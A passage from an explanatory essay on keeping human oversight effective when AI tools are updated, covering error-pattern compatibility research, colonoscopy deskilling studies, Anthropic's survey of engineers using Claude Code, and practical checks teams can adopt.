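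In the third row, Amira is still careful and uses her experience to decide when to override the AI, but she now applies that care to 20 claims that the AI gets right. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help much unless someone also told her where to look.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, who played a game about spotting defective objects. An AI called Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as mistakes on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. These players earned more if the remaining errors fit the old pattern. If the errors followed a new pattern, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern.

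The players recovered because they saw the result of every decision immediately. Amira might wait months for an appeal, and she will never hear about most of the people who were wrongly refused and gave up. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people also take longer to adapt when they don't understand how a model's reasoning has changed. The game was deliberately abstract and required no existing skill, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does in offices or hospitals.

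### What compatibility costs

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating the share that the new version also gets right. In Amira's office the old version was right on 80 claims. If the update moves the errors to recent movers, the new version is right on 65 of those 80 and scores 81%. If the errors stay with self-employed claims, it scores 100%. An exact copy of the old version would also score 100%, so a buyer needs to know the new version's accuracy as well.

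Developers don't get compatibility automatically. The researchers trained an early model on 200 examples and a later one on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The later models performed better on all three, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A routine update probably involves a smaller change, but a supplier who switches to an entirely new model may cause as much disruption.

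The researchers' remedy is to change what the model learns to avoid. Training normally penalises every error in the same way, whatever the previous version did. They add a further penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (penalty on cases the old version got right)

If λ is 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts double. Raising λ from zero at first made the new models more compatible with the old ones, with little loss of accuracy. Pushing compatibility higher reduced accuracy much more, because preserving the old model's correct answers meant losing improvements elsewhere.

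Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how long people take to relearn and how soon the next update arrives. Suppose Amira's supplier could offer a version with 17 errors, all on self-employed claims, instead of the one with 15 errors in new places. With the 17-error version, she keeps earning $3.20 per 100 claims. With the 15-error version, she earns $0.20 on the first 100, then $3.40 per 100 if she has learned the new pattern by then. She needs another 15 weeks to make up the $3 she lost, so she never recovers it if the supplier moves the errors every three months.

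A supplier could also fit an update to each user's experience. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) found that this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. But Amira's warning about recent movers would then be useless to a colleague whose version fails on something else.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

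An update can make a worker's knowledge of an AI tool outdated without affecting her other skills, but long use of a tool might weaken those skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals track the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each done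 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and motivated when it is off.

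The study had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. The workload, for example, increased. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres were seeing different patients, and doctors may have had less time for each. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether time was a factor.

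The last row of the table also doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that doctors had only come to depend on the tool. In that case, we would expect them to do at least as well with the AI on as they did before it arrived. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, somewhat fewer than before, although the difference could be chance. If it wasn't, either they had become worse at searching even with help, or something else had made adenomas harder to find. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

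If the decline is real, it also affects how to read trials of the tool. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised detection by three points, even though both figures are below the same doctors' detection rate before they had the tool.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's results before and after AI were almost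 the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did only about two dozen examinations or fewer in the last phase.

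A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, though doctors may improve in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence as inconsistent, which is fair. Hospitals have reason to measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but not yet to assume that AI has made that performance worse.

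### Engineers who supervise the tool their employer sells

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the respondents were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Newer models have long since replaced the ones the respondents used. The study is still useful because it describes the habits of people who were using AI for much of their work earlier than most.

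They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, and code they would soon throw away. They mostly kept for themselves design decisions and anything that depended on knowing how the organisation worked. Many expected to hand over more of this work as the models improved.

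How the engineers checked Claude's work depended on what they already knew. Some used Claude mainly on familiar code, where they could spot a mistake. Others used it for work they did not know well, such as a backend engineer who built a complex user interface with it. A security engineer described one proposal as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented but inexperienced colleague might have. A less experienced engineer might have accepted it. One person compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. That trust is reasonable if the tool has proved reliable, but a developer may not discover a security hole as soon as a driver discovers a wrong turn.

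Employees also began taking their questions to Claude first. One said that 80–90% of their questions now went to it. About half of those interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as before, but others saw less of them. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. They may not get the warnings that come with a colleague's answer, for example that a page of the documentation is two years old. At Amazon, an AI tool relied on an outdated page of this kind and misled an engineer.

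Several people worried about their skills. The study calls this a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to check Claude's code but may lose those skills by letting Claude write it. One engineer cared more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work without it. Some occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay in practice. Others were unconcerned, and one doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was. Programmers have given up skills before, when newer languages began managing memory for them, and most do their jobs well without those skills. The study recorded these opinions but did not test anyone's skills, so its results don't show who was right.

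Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew the subject well. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

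An accountant who builds a tax calculator with Claude may therefore be better able to notice a wrong result than a programmer who knows nothing about tax. This makes the loss of coding skill seem less serious for some work. But the study counted a session as a success when people achieved what they had set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. An accountant who has never thought about security won't ask for a security test, so the session can count as a success even if the calculator has a security flaw.

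### Fewer overrides, and larger ones

For many tasks, people should override an AI less often as it improves. If an update cuts an AI's errors from 20 in 100 cases to three, someone who still overrides it 15 times must replace at least 12 right answers with wrong ones. An employer who demanded a minimum number of overrides as proof of oversight would therefore encourage mistakes.

Private information is the main exception, because a more capable model that reads the same out-of-date file will make the same mistake. Staff can still catch that mistake until someone connects the model to current records. As models get better at reasoning, workers' useful objections will increasingly be about facts the model lacks.

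When errors are rarer, each one also takes longer to find. If a check takes two minutes and the AI is wrong once in five cases, a careful reviewer finds an error about every ten minutes. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, finding one takes almost seven hours. A pharmacist may be right to spend that long looking for an error that could kill someone. For an error like a badly worded product description, it is a poor use of time, and an employer could check a small sample instead.

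AI agents change what people can disagree with. At Anthropic, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in an average session roughly doubled between February and August 2025, from about ten to 21. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nobody can accept or reject each of the hundreds of small choices in such a task, so people have to raise any disagreement about the plan before the work starts and about the result when it ends.

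Objecting to an AI agent's plan is much easier than objecting to its finished work. Suppose an agent proposes to rewrite an old payment system, and an engineer knows that a small repair would do. She can say so in ten minutes. If she waits until the next day, she has to argue for throwing away thousands of lines of working code that a colleague is waiting to use. She can also decide before the agent starts what would convince her that the result is right, such as last month's payments coming out the same to the penny. If she waits until the work is finished, she may settle for whatever tests the agent ran.

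Override rates become even less informative. An engineer who changes the plan twice and then accepts the result has disagreed in the most useful way, but a log of accepted results would record only her agreement.

### What a team can do when the tool changes

Most of the advice on managing a change of AI is sensible but has little direct evidence behind it:

| Measure | Evidence in these studies |
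|---|---|
| Train the new version to avoid new errors | Tested on three sets of data. In a separate game, players did better when an update introduced no new errors |
| Tell users about the change | Partly tested. A notice can help to repair trust after failures |
| Retest the tool on familiar cases | No test of whether it helps staff decide better |
| Share a record of its errors | No test |
| Practise without the tool | Doctors recommend it and some engineers do it, but no test of whether it preserves skill |
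| Change who checks what | No test |

Announcing an update is the easiest of these. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports, from earlier experiments, that people often keep trusting a model after an update makes it worse, and that even a simple notice of the change can help repair trust after a failure. But repaired trust is only good if the new version deserves it. Telling Amira that "accuracy has improved to 85%" would be true but would encourage her to accept the 15 new errors. She needs to know which kinds of claim the new version handles better, which it handles worse and which nobody has tested.

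The supplier may be unable to explain what changed in a new version. Bansal and colleagues note that it is often impossible to summarise a change to a model in terms people can understand, and that frequent updates leave little time to retrain users. A team can find some of the changes itself by keeping a set of old cases with known answers and running each new version on them before anyone relies on it. The most useful output is a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Staff who know the work can then look for what those cases have in common.

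A small test set can reveal a big shift. If Amira's team retested 20 claims from people who are not self-employed, the set would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of the new errors. But if a new version is wrong on only one claim in 100, a test of 20 will miss the problem about four times in five. The team should therefore keep checking a random sample of accepted claims after the update, especially in the first few weeks.

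A shared record of the AI's errors saves each person from discovering them alone. Each entry needs a date and a version number, because Allegheny's call screeners were still passing on beliefs about a model the county had since changed. When a retest shows that an old fault is gone, someone should delete the entry, or the team will keep overriding good advice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let essential skills lapse. They recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published alongside the letter, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating"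 and asked for proper trials.

The audits are a good idea whatever the trials find, because a hospital can't detect a decline in skill without measuring it. The case for AI-off periods is weaker than it looks. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, far more than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI did cause the fall, routine work without the tool was not enough to prevent it. Practice on recorded examinations, where doctors find out what they missed, might work better and would not withhold a helpful tool from patients.

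An employer also has to decide which skills are worth practising. Staff need to be able to work without the tool if it might fail during a shift and the work can't wait. Elsewhere they may only need to recognise a bad result, which calls for different practice. A software team could give a junior engineer an agent's finished work with a known fault in it, ask her to find the fault, and have a senior colleague go through what she missed. This would also bring back some of the conversations that used to start when junior staff asked questions.

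Finally, the team has to move its checks to where the errors now are. After the update, Amira no longer needs to work those 20 claims by hand, and her manager should let her spend that time on recent movers even if the official procedure still lists "self-employed". When the team uses agents, someone who knows the business may be the right person to approve the plan, and a security specialist may be the right person to examine the result. Amazon requires two people to review changes to critical systems, which is one way to assign such checks, but two reviewers who both look at the code may still miss that the agent solved the wrong problem.
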